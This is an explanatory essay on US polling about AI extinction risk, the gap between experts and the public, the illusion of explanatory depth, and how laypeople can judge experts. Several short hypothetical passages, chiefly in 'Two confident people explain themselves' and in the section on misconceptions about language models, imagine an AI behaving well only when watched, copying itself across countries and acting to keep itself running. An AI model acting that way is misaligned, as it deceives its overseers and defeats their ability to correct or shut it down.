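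Americans' general mood about AI has hardly changed in two years when pollsters ask the same question. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 51% were more concerned than excited in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points in the latest survey. The big change came before 2024, since the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one now, though Pew's 2021 question also included a short definition of AI.

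Worry about particular effects of AI has grown more recently. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% think AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

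Americans tend to worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

### September 2026 as a natural test

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he had also worked at OpenAI and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger then backed him publicly, adding to his estimate of over 10% that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within the week.

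That is an enormous audience for an argument about AI safety, but one person can account for several views, many users live outside the United States, and some will have scrolled past without reading. News coverage also reached people who never use X. Nobody knows what share of Americans took in the warning, or how many heard only that somebody at an AI company thought everyone might die.

Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* from September 13 to 15. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The coverage rounded the total of 63% up to about two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

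The word "now" in that headline implies a change, which one poll can't establish. Respondents also said only that they saw at least a moderate risk, not that they were terrified. Majorities had already given gloomy answers before Coxon resigned. In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled for Yahoo News said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles notes. Landymore also concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. That doesn't show that the half who saw the warnings as sincere agreed with them, since a person can think Hubinger is sincere but wrong.

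A fair test has to ask the same question before and after September 8. Quinnipiac did this with its question about daily life, and the share expecting more harm than good went from 55% in March to 53% in September. If the two polls were of similar size, the margin of error on the difference is nearly four points even before allowing for weighting, so sampling error could hide a rise of a point or two but not one of ten points. The 73% for human survival has no earlier figure from the same question. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found 80% very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, which is a different question, so the lower September figure doesn't mean that concern fell.

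In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024, that had dropped to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Between 2023 and mid-September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov headlined its September 18–21 poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026).

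Both pollsters can be right, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life and YouGov asked about the end of the human race. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can become much more afraid of superintelligence without changing their mind about the chatbot. Quinnipiac's question also can't detect when someone's fear grows. A person who expected more harm than good in March, and became much more worried after reading Hubinger's post in September, would have given the same answer both times.

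A 19-point rise among liberals would add only about five points to the national figure if liberals are about a quarter of adults and no one else's views changed. Some of that rise may have happened before September, since YouGov's comparison starts in 2023 and Quinnipiac's starts in March 2026. YouGov (2026) also draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, so its samples may differ from Quinnipiac's in ways that weighting doesn't fix.

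The difference between the questions is probably the main explanation. The episode seems quite unlikely to have turned many people against AI in their daily lives. It is much harder to tell whether it made more people fear extinction. Even a clear rise in that fear would be difficult to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger, because Amodei published an essay the same week calling for the top US companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it.

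### How many people expect extinction

The share of people who seem to expect human extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded and which answers are counted. In spring 2023, a YouGov poll with no time limit found that 44% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 US adults about specific time periods, only 22% considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The two polls also used slightly different answer scales, so the time limits may not account for the whole difference.

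The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that has tracked awareness of the subject since 2022, asks people, without suggesting AI, to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts answers such as "robots" or "computers" as AI, but not "technology". In August 2026, 34% named AI.

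| What respondents said about AI | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | April 2023 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| At least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | April 2023 | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| Likely to make humanity extinct | May–June 2026 | 27% | The Argument |
| One of three events that could cause extinction (unprompted) | August 2026 | 34% | Existential Risk Observatory |
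| Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| At least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University |

Opinion changed between 2023 and 2026, but the order of the rows depends more on how strong a claim each answer is. That AI *could* threaten survival is a very weak claim. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous in the *Politico* poll, because a respondent might be almost certain that AI will destroy humanity or that it could.

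People who choose the same answer on a verbal scale may also disagree about the probability. "Somewhat likely" might mean 60% to one person and 10% to another, particularly when the event is human extinction and 10% already feels high. Asking for a percentage removes that ambiguity. A 2023 survey asked US adults for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The estimated average for the population was 26%, but the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%.

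All three figures can describe the same group. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73%, their mean is 26%, their median is 15% and their most common answer is 1%. A journalist could truthfully report either that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction or that the typical answer is one in a hundred. The median is the safer summary, since a few very high answers have little effect on it.

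Numerical answers can also be hard to interpret, because some people answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea. The answer format can affect estimates too, so AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* collected them from about 570 people by text box, slider and buttons showing ranges. It asked for the chance of extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity develops very advanced AI, so respondents didn't have to judge whether such AI will arrive. The big polls that followed Coxon's resignation asked for answers in words rather than numbers, which makes it hard to say how the median American's p(doom) has changed since 2023.

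### How firm the answers are

People will answer questions they have never thought about. A respondent with no view on superintelligence has a few seconds to produce one, and may draw on a film, last week's headlines or the wording of the question. Survey researchers call the result a pseudo-opinion. Rethink Priorities worried about pseudo-opinions in its own poll, and was also running a qualitative project to learn how people think about such questions. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the write-up of an earlier Existential Risk Observatory survey of 300 people, reports that some participants didn't take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves. It cautions against giving the 24% much weight on its own.

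Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out (agreement bias), so a poll that asks whether AI threatens humanity will find more fear than one that makes them choose between two opposite statements. Asking "How concerned are you?" creates a milder form of the same problem, since it implies that there is something to be concerned about. In 2023, YouGov found 58–61% in favour of a proposed pause in AI research. Rethink Priorities found 51% after it dropped a reference to more than a thousand signatories and mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed.

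The answers a poll offers also affect results on policy questions. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac University offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Apparently, many people who prefer a pause to continuing would accept a slowdown instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

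Opt-in panels add careless and insincere answers, which distort small percentages the most. Suppose that 1% of people hold some extreme view, and that one respondent in ten clicks at random among five options. The poll will then show about 3% holding it. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Random clicking distorts a figure like 53% far less, though it could still be part of the reason so many people pick the most dramatic answer.

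Even sincere fears may take up little of a person's attention. In 2023, 72% of US adults told Rethink Priorities that in their daily lives they worried about AI only a little or not at all. When respondents had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In The Argument's 2026 poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

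The headline's "don't care" is too harsh. Voters could choose only two issues, and some may rank the cost of living higher because they think politicians can do something about it. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* also reports that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in polling by Blue Rose Research, although the worry there was largely about the economy. Still, most people who believed that AI would probably kill everyone they know would surely put it in their top two. Many respondents who call extinction "likely" probably hold that belief loosely.

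Their use of AI is weaker evidence of how firmly they hold their beliefs. SmarterArticles finds it strange that so many Americans fear destruction by AI while 85% of those who have used chatbots find them at least somewhat helpful. But a person with a firm and frightening belief might sensibly keep using a chatbot, because giving it up would mean losing a useful tool and would hardly change the risk.

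The best way to test how firmly people hold a belief is to ask the same people again. The share of people in Pew's surveys who are concerned about AI has barely changed since 2024, but it could stay steady even if many individuals changed their minds in opposite directions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in its previous survey in February and March. Asking about extinction from AI in repeat interviews like these would be better evidence of how firmly people believe in it than another national percentage, because it would show whether individuals give the same answer twice.

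### The gap between experts and the public

AI experts are much more positive about AI than the public is. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on surveys of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| View in 2024 | Experts | Public |
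|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |

A smaller survey from 2025 had similar results. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 academics and industry practitioners with 212 members of the public, most of them European. AI's present effect on society was negative according to 83% of the public and 46% of the practitioners. The gap was slightly smaller for AI's future effect, which 77% and 51% expected to be negative. The researchers recruited through university email lists, Reddit and a survey-swapping site, and 30% of the public sample worked in technology, so the percentages don't represent any national population.

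The gap plausibly reflects public error, because experts know what the systems can do and laypeople's forecasts in the 2022 tournament were clearly less accurate than those of specialists and superforecasters. Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to become better informed, but also want practitioners to engage more with people outside the industry. In 2023, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 15%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The researchers' question also covered severe disempowerment and set no deadline, both of which should have raised their estimate.

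Surveys of AI experts may understate the risk because people who expect AI to do good are more likely to build a career in it, and those who do are often well paid. Selection can also make surveys overstate the risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts researcher survey because he thought many of its questions took an existential-risk perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's 5% median is too high. Pew didn't weight its experts' answers because nobody has reliable figures for the make-up of the profession, and it says the answers represent only the experts who responded.

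Experts also disagree among themselves along lines that have little to do with technical knowledge. In Pew Research Center's survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts working at companies. The gender difference suggests that something besides expertise shapes the answers, but it can't explain the whole gap with the public, since female experts were three times as likely as women in general to expect a positive effect (36% against 12%).

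Some of the gap is not a factual disagreement. An expert whose skills are in demand and an illustrator who is losing commissions can both be right about whether AI will benefit them personally. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated scenarios drawn from a list of 71. Experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. The groups also differed in their values. In forming an overall judgement, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, while the experts gave it about a third as much.

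That difference in weights alone can change a judgment from positive to negative. Suppose two people both score an application 2 for benefit and 5 for risk, but one uses the public's weights and the other uses the experts'. The first gets a value of 2 − 5/2, or −0.5, and the second gets 2 − 5/3, or about +0.3. Better information wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the benefit and the risk.

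Whether the gap between the public and the experts shows error therefore depends on the question. In 20 years, job counts will show whose forecast was closer. There may never be an answer to whether AI's effect on the country is "positive", because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was worth it. Whether AI will cause extinction is a factual question, but nobody can score the forecasts, and most AI researchers are not specialists in extinction risk.

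Fear of AI does not simply fade as people learn more about it. In the late-2024 YouGov poll that MarketingProfs describes, 36% of all adults were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and nobody checked whether they were right.

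## Why people feel they understand AI better than they do

People tend to think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Many adults, for example, feel they know how a zipper works until they have to describe what the slider does to the teeth. This illusion may help explain why people who have only heard about AI risk secondhand can still feel sure about it.

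The illusion of understanding differs from both ignorance and misconception. Someone who admits to having no idea how a chatbot produces sentences has no illusion about it. A misconception is a false belief, such as that a chatbot looks up each answer in a database, and people can hold one tentatively. People can also have the illusion when everything they believe about chatbots is true, if they know much less than they think.

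The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, note that it occurs only in people with low competence, while the illusion of explanatory depth affects almost everyone. Part of the Dunning-Kruger effect is statistical, because some people score badly through bad luck and will look overconfident even if they judged their own ability correctly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* reports that researchers still debate how much of the effect this explains, and suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth may also contribute to the effect.

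### Rate, explain, rate again

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002 with a procedure that later researchers have often adapted. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the steps:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
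3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these, showing how the steps connect.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People's first ratings of their understanding averaged around the middle of the scale, the psychologist Steven Sloman recalls in an interview with Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*. The ratings fell after people tried to explain the mechanisms. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence.

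Chromik and colleagues list four likely reasons people overestimate their understanding. People overestimate how much they remember of what they have seen. They can name the main parts of a system and assume they know how the parts work. They find it hard to tell what a complete explanation of something complicated would include, whereas an answer about a capital city is either right or wrong. They also rarely practise explaining things. The second reason seems especially relevant to AI, because people can pick up terms like "neural network", "training data" and "alignment" from the news without learning what any of them involves.

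People may also answer an easier question than the one the researcher meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could sincerely say that they know, in this sense, how it works.

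### What the drop in ratings measures

This ambiguity is a problem for the experiments too. If people first rate whether they can use a zipper, and only later realise that the question was about its mechanism, their ratings will fall even if they never overestimated their understanding of it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) offer an account of this kind in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. People might also give lower ratings the second time because they have had longer to think.

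Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested both possibilities in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. Participants rated how well they understood six things, tried to explain one, then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, the instructions defined understanding from the start as being able to state how each step causes the next. A control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

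| Experiment | What people rated | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: devices | The device they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1: devices | Devices they did not explain | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2: devices | The device they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2: devices | Devices they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2: devices | All six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
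| 3: devices, nature and economics | The thing they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3: devices, nature and economics | Things they did not explain | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3: devices, nature and economics | All six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell even with the clearer instructions, so misreading the question can't fully explain the drop. But in the second experiment, ratings also fell about half as much among people who had only copied text, so studies without such a control group probably overestimate the illusion.

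People who had tried to explain how a speedometer works also felt that they knew less about how snow forms. At least part of this drop must be a general loss of confidence. The usual account is that explaining something exposes the gaps in what one knows about it, but a bad explanation of a speedometer can't expose gaps in what one knows about snow. The drops were larger for things people hadn't explained, but Meyers and colleagues warn against making much of that because the pattern varied from item to item.

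A general loss of confidence doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement, since those who do understand a subject will lower their ratings too. Meyers's 2024 thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, offers a way to distinguish this general loss from a more accurate correction. Meyers used ChatGPT to grade people's explanations and found that their ratings of their own understanding fell further when they had overestimated how well they could explain, but only for the thing they had explained. Failing to explain something thus seems to teach people a little about how well they understand that subject and to make them feel temporarily less knowledgeable about most others. Meyers also found no illusion in an experiment that added common procedures to the list of things to rate, so the effect depends on what else people are rating.

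### Borrowing understanding from experts

Laypeople's beliefs about AI risk usually start from someone else's understanding. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, by Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, examines how other people's understanding affects our sense of our own. Sloman and Rabb invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, and described them briefly without explaining them. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not.

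The first experiment in *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (Brown University, 2016) had 69 participants. Those who read that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it at 2.42 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.79 for the others, although neither group had learned anything about how it worked. The difference remained in a later experiment (2.10 against 1.90), even though the researchers had reminded participants that a description is not an explanation. Another experiment found no sign that people were merely giving in to social pressure or judging how easy the phenomenon would be to understand. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture* reports the same pattern in China.

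People's sense of understanding also depended on whether scientists could share what they knew. Participants rated their own understanding at 1.77 on average when they read that scientists understood a phenomenon but had to keep it secret for the government, compared with 1.93 when scientists could share their knowledge and 1.63 when scientists had none. AI companies also keep much of what they know confidential, so their staff's expertise may raise the public's sense of understanding less than published research does.

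The effect is small, and all of these averages are near the bottom of the scale. Most people have no prior opinion about glowing rocks, but the effect also appears for policy issues, on which they have many. *How others drive our sense of understanding of policies* (2020) found it among supporters of both parties, in five experiments with 1,767 participants. People's sense of understanding influenced their attitudes, while their actual knowledge did not.

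Sloman and Rabb compared people who read that experts understood something with people who read that experts didn't, but had no control group that read nothing about experts. *The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* added that control group in three experiments with 1,080 people. Participants who read that experts understood felt no more knowledgeable than the control group, while those who read that experts did not understand felt less knowledgeable than both other groups. This changes the meaning of Sloman and Rabb's result, because hearing about knowledgeable experts doesn't seem to raise people's sense of understanding above its normal level. People may assume that somebody understands, and lose some confidence when they learn otherwise.

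AI is a good subject for testing this because many of the people who build AI models say openly that they do not fully understand them. If the result carries over, laypeople who hear this should feel that they understand AI less. It's harder to guess what they would conclude about the danger. Some might become less sure of any estimate, while others might take the experts' ignorance as a reason for alarm.

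Listeners may also take the admission to mean more than it does. Engineers know how they trained a model and what arithmetic it performs, but often can't say why that arithmetic produces a particular answer. The loan-risk model in Chromik and colleagues' study is a much simpler example. It combined the votes of 100 decision trees, and a person can read any one tree but can't feasibly follow all of them together.

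### Whether explaining makes people more moderate

If strong opinions rest on an illusion of understanding, exposing the illusion should weaken them. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, using policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, then explained how two of them work. After explaining, their average rating of their understanding of those two policies fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

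The researchers measured how extreme people's positions were by their distance, from 0 to 3, from the middle of a seven-point scale of support. Among people who gave their position both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them might have felt obliged to back down after a poor explanation, so a second group gave their positions only after explaining, and their average was 1.19.

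The second experiment compared explaining how a policy works with giving reasons for one's position on it. Someone who supports a flat tax can give fairness as a reason without knowing how the tax would affect government revenue. Among the 112 people whose answers the researchers analysed, those who explained the mechanism became more moderate, but those who listed reasons did not. In a third experiment, people chose what to do with a 20-cent bonus. Among those who started with the strongest views, people who had explained a policy were less likely than those who had listed reasons to donate to a group campaigning for their side.

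Larger studies have not confirmed the effect on attitudes. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment with 306 people and then with 405, and ran a version of the third with 343. Participants again felt they understood the policies less, but their positions were just as extreme as before. In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after its political conflict, using more controversial issues. Positions were more extreme when people had set out their understanding of a policy.

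FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records both of these attempts as failures. That is right about moderation, but the word "failed" leaves out that Crawford and Ruscio did find the drop in felt understanding. People can evidently admit that they don't know how a policy works and still support it just as strongly, perhaps because their support rests on values or loyalties and never depended on how the policy works.

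Exposing the illusion might instead make people more willing to listen to others. Humiston (2023) hypothesised that a persuasive argument would have more effect on people after they had tried to explain a policy. In earlier work, Meyers and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect with expert opinion. People who had failed to explain an economic issue revised their opinions more after seeing a consensus among economists than after seeing an identical consensus among the public. The same happened after people had tried to explain how a helicopter takes off. Failing at an explanation may therefore make people pay more attention to who is speaking, even if it doesn't make their views more moderate.

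### What people get wrong about language models

The illusion can leave a misconception unexamined for years. People have many misconceptions about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and most contain some truth. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls them folk theories and points out that researchers and policymakers hold them too.

| Belief | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
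|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete" | Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text | Further training changes the model, and products connect it to tools |
| "It's the average of the internet" | The model learns patterns from a huge body of text | Prompts and settings strongly affect which patterns appear in an answer |
| "It only repeats its training data" | Models sometimes reproduce text word for word | They also recombine what they have learned |
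| "It remembers everything about me", or "nothing" | Chatting with a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set in training | A product can store conversations separately and reuse them |
| "Safety training is a removable filter" | Products can have separate safety filters | Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
| "It thinks like a person", or "It understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without human-like minds | Good performance is real, but doesn't establish beliefs or desires |

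Some of these beliefs can affect how people judge AI risk. A person who thinks of a model as autocomplete may find it absurd that we could lose control of it. But Lin explains that a product can treat a model's output as an action, such as a database query, then feed the result back to the model and repeat. Each call only predicts text, but the loop as a whole can make decisions. People who imagine a human-like mind can make the opposite mistake and fear that an AI will resent its makers. But instrumental convergence could lead a system to keep itself running without resentment or any other emotion.

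Lin's list classifies beliefs but doesn't measure how many people hold each one. User studies that Lin cites do show people confusing generating text with searching for existing text, and misunderstanding what a chatbot stores.

Beliefs about what a language model is can also change within minutes. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions, than the other groups did. The researchers found the same in a second study of 604 people nine months later. If a short video can change someone's belief,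 they probably didn't have much of an explanation for it.

The machine video explained how models generate text, but it did not reduce the mental capacities viewers attributed to them. Learning a little about the mechanism still had a practical benefit, since it made viewers less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

### Feeling that one understands an algorithm

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who use AI predictions. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a prediction of whether the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction. The researchers observed 40 people in person and ran the study online with another 107. Participants felt they understood the system less well after the researchers tested their understanding. Seeing why the model made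 a few predictions had apparently made them feel they knew how it made all of them. Technical training doesn't reliably prevent this, since Chromik and colleagues cite research in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers also accepted visual explanations of a model without questioning them.

People may also not notice when their understanding of a system gets worse. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) added noise to a system that judges whether sentences are positive or negative. Participants became worse at predicting its output but rated it just as predictable as before. The paper suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth may be responsible, because participants had their own opinion of each sentence and could mistake it for knowledge of the system. The researchers have not tested this explanation.

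*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that when 128 people looked at charts of how an AI system reaches its results, explanations written by a language model increased their sense of understanding and their trust. Perceived understanding rose about as much among participants with a master's degree or higher as among those with less education. Participants rated their own understanding, so explanations that only sounded clear could have produced the same rise. Similarly, people who feel more confident after a public talk on AI risk may not understand the subject any better.

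In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, wrote their explanations and then rated them. One group first put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same answers without the chatbot, and a third received nothing. The gap between prediction and later self-rating was largest in the chatbot group, whose explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who had only read the answers.

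Both groups received identical information, so the difference must come from how they received it. Students who can ask a chatbot may read its answer less carefully, or may mistake what it can tell them for what they already know. The study needs repeating because each group had only about 34 people, assuming the groups were equal in size. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who feels well informed after asking a chatbot to explain AI risk.

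Nobody appears to have measured the illusion for AI risk. It probably extends to a subject as complicated as controlling superintelligence, but that is an inference from experiments on zippers, tax policy, loan predictions and chatbot answers. A direct test would ask people to rate how well they understand how AI could cause a catastrophe and to give their p(doom). Half would then explain how it could happen while the other half copied out some text, and both groups would answer the same questions again.

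### Two confident people explain themselves

People can mistake knowledge of one step for knowledge of a whole process. Suppose a man is sure that AI poses no danger because "we can just switch it off". He knows a lot about the last step, pulling the plug. But to describe the whole process, he would have to explain who would notice that something was wrong, and how, if the system behaved well whenever people were watching. He would also have to explain who would decide to shut it down if hospitals or banks had come to depend on it, what they would switch off if copies were running in several countries, and what the system might do beforehand to keep itself running.

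A woman who is sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone has to explain why its developers would give it goals that conflict with human survival, or fail to notice that they had. She also has to explain how software would get enough power in the physical world, why neither people nor other AI systems would stop it, and why everyone would die rather than just many people. If she has read about instrumental convergence, she may be able to explain the goals well but have almost nothing to say about how the AI would kill everyone.

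Both would have found it easier to give reasons. He could have said that people have always controlled their machines, and she could have said that cleverer species displace weaker ones. Neither reason describes a mechanism, so giving it would not have exposed a gap in their understanding.

A person who is fairly sure of each step should be much less sure of the whole. Suppose the man gives a 90% chance that someone notices in time, an 80% chance that the people responsible then agree to act, and an 80% chance that they then reach every copy that matters. His chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. If the woman gives each of her four steps an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, she gets about 41%. Neither total is a fair estimate of the risk. Anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, and each person has described only one route,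 when there may be other ways to stop a dangerous system and other ways for one to kill people.

After the exercise, both should probably be less confident in their estimates, but that doesn't mean the estimates should move towards 50%. Fernbach and colleagues counted a move towards the middle of their scale as moderation, which makes sense for support for a tax but not for a probability, where the middle isn't neutral. Someone who raised her estimate of extinction from 2% to 30% only because she couldn't explain her view would count as more moderate, but there would be no reason to think her estimate was more accurate. If the replications are a guide, many people would admit that they understood less than they had thought and still give their original estimate.

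### Believing something on trust

A belief can be reasonable even if the person who holds it can't explain it. Hardly anyone can explain in detail how a vaccine produces immunity, but plenty of people are right to rely on one. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that laypeople can't carry well-developed theories of how the world works in their heads, and that professional scientists may not be so different. Science succeeds anyway because scientists use what others understand. The psychologist Michael Smithson similarly told The Brown Daily Herald (2017) that for most purposes people need to know only "which expert to turn to".

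A good objection to demanding that everyone explain AI risk before having an opinion on it is that people can knowingly rely on experts. A woman who says "I think the risk is about 10% because researchers I trust think so, and I couldn't tell you how it would happen" has no illusion of explanatory depth, because she knows her belief rests on the researchers' judgment. If they changed their minds, she would have a reason to change hers.

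The illusion causes trouble when people forget that they are relying on someone else. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes understanding, which is an ability, from the sense of understanding, which is a feeling that often occurs without it. Someone who treats the feeling as evidence may count an expert's opinion twice. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, then hears an expert give a warning that she considers twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to about 10%. If she then feels that she sees for herself why the expert is right, and treats that feeling as separate evidence of the same strength, her estimate will rise to about 17%, even though she has learned only what one expert thinks. If the expert had been reassuring, the same mistake would have made her estimate too low.

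People who know they rely on experts still have to judge whether those experts deserve their trust. Rabb told The Brown Daily Herald that people should think about why they believe those who say they understand, because "maybe they don't".

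## How a non-specialist can tell which experts to trust

A layperson who relies on an expert still needs reasons, but they can be reasons about the expert. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that she has good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. She may be unable to assess or even understand the expert's evidence, but she needs to know that the expert has investigated the claim.

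Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group then spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. If physicists can't check all of their own paper, a layperson who insists on working everything out for herself will mostly end up with cruder beliefs. Hardwig concludes that she can raise objections but should let the experts judge whether those objections succeed.

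This advice works when the experts agree. When even the best of them disagree, Hardwig thinks a non-specialist must either suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on a nonrational basis. Suspending belief about AI risk is hard for a voter choosing between candidates with different AI policies, or a student deciding whether to train for a job in AI safety, because each has to act as though the risk had a particular size.

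### A novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival while remaining a novice. He compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might let a novice assess experts in a similar way:

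- the arguments each expert gives, and how they fare against the other's
- whether other experts agree
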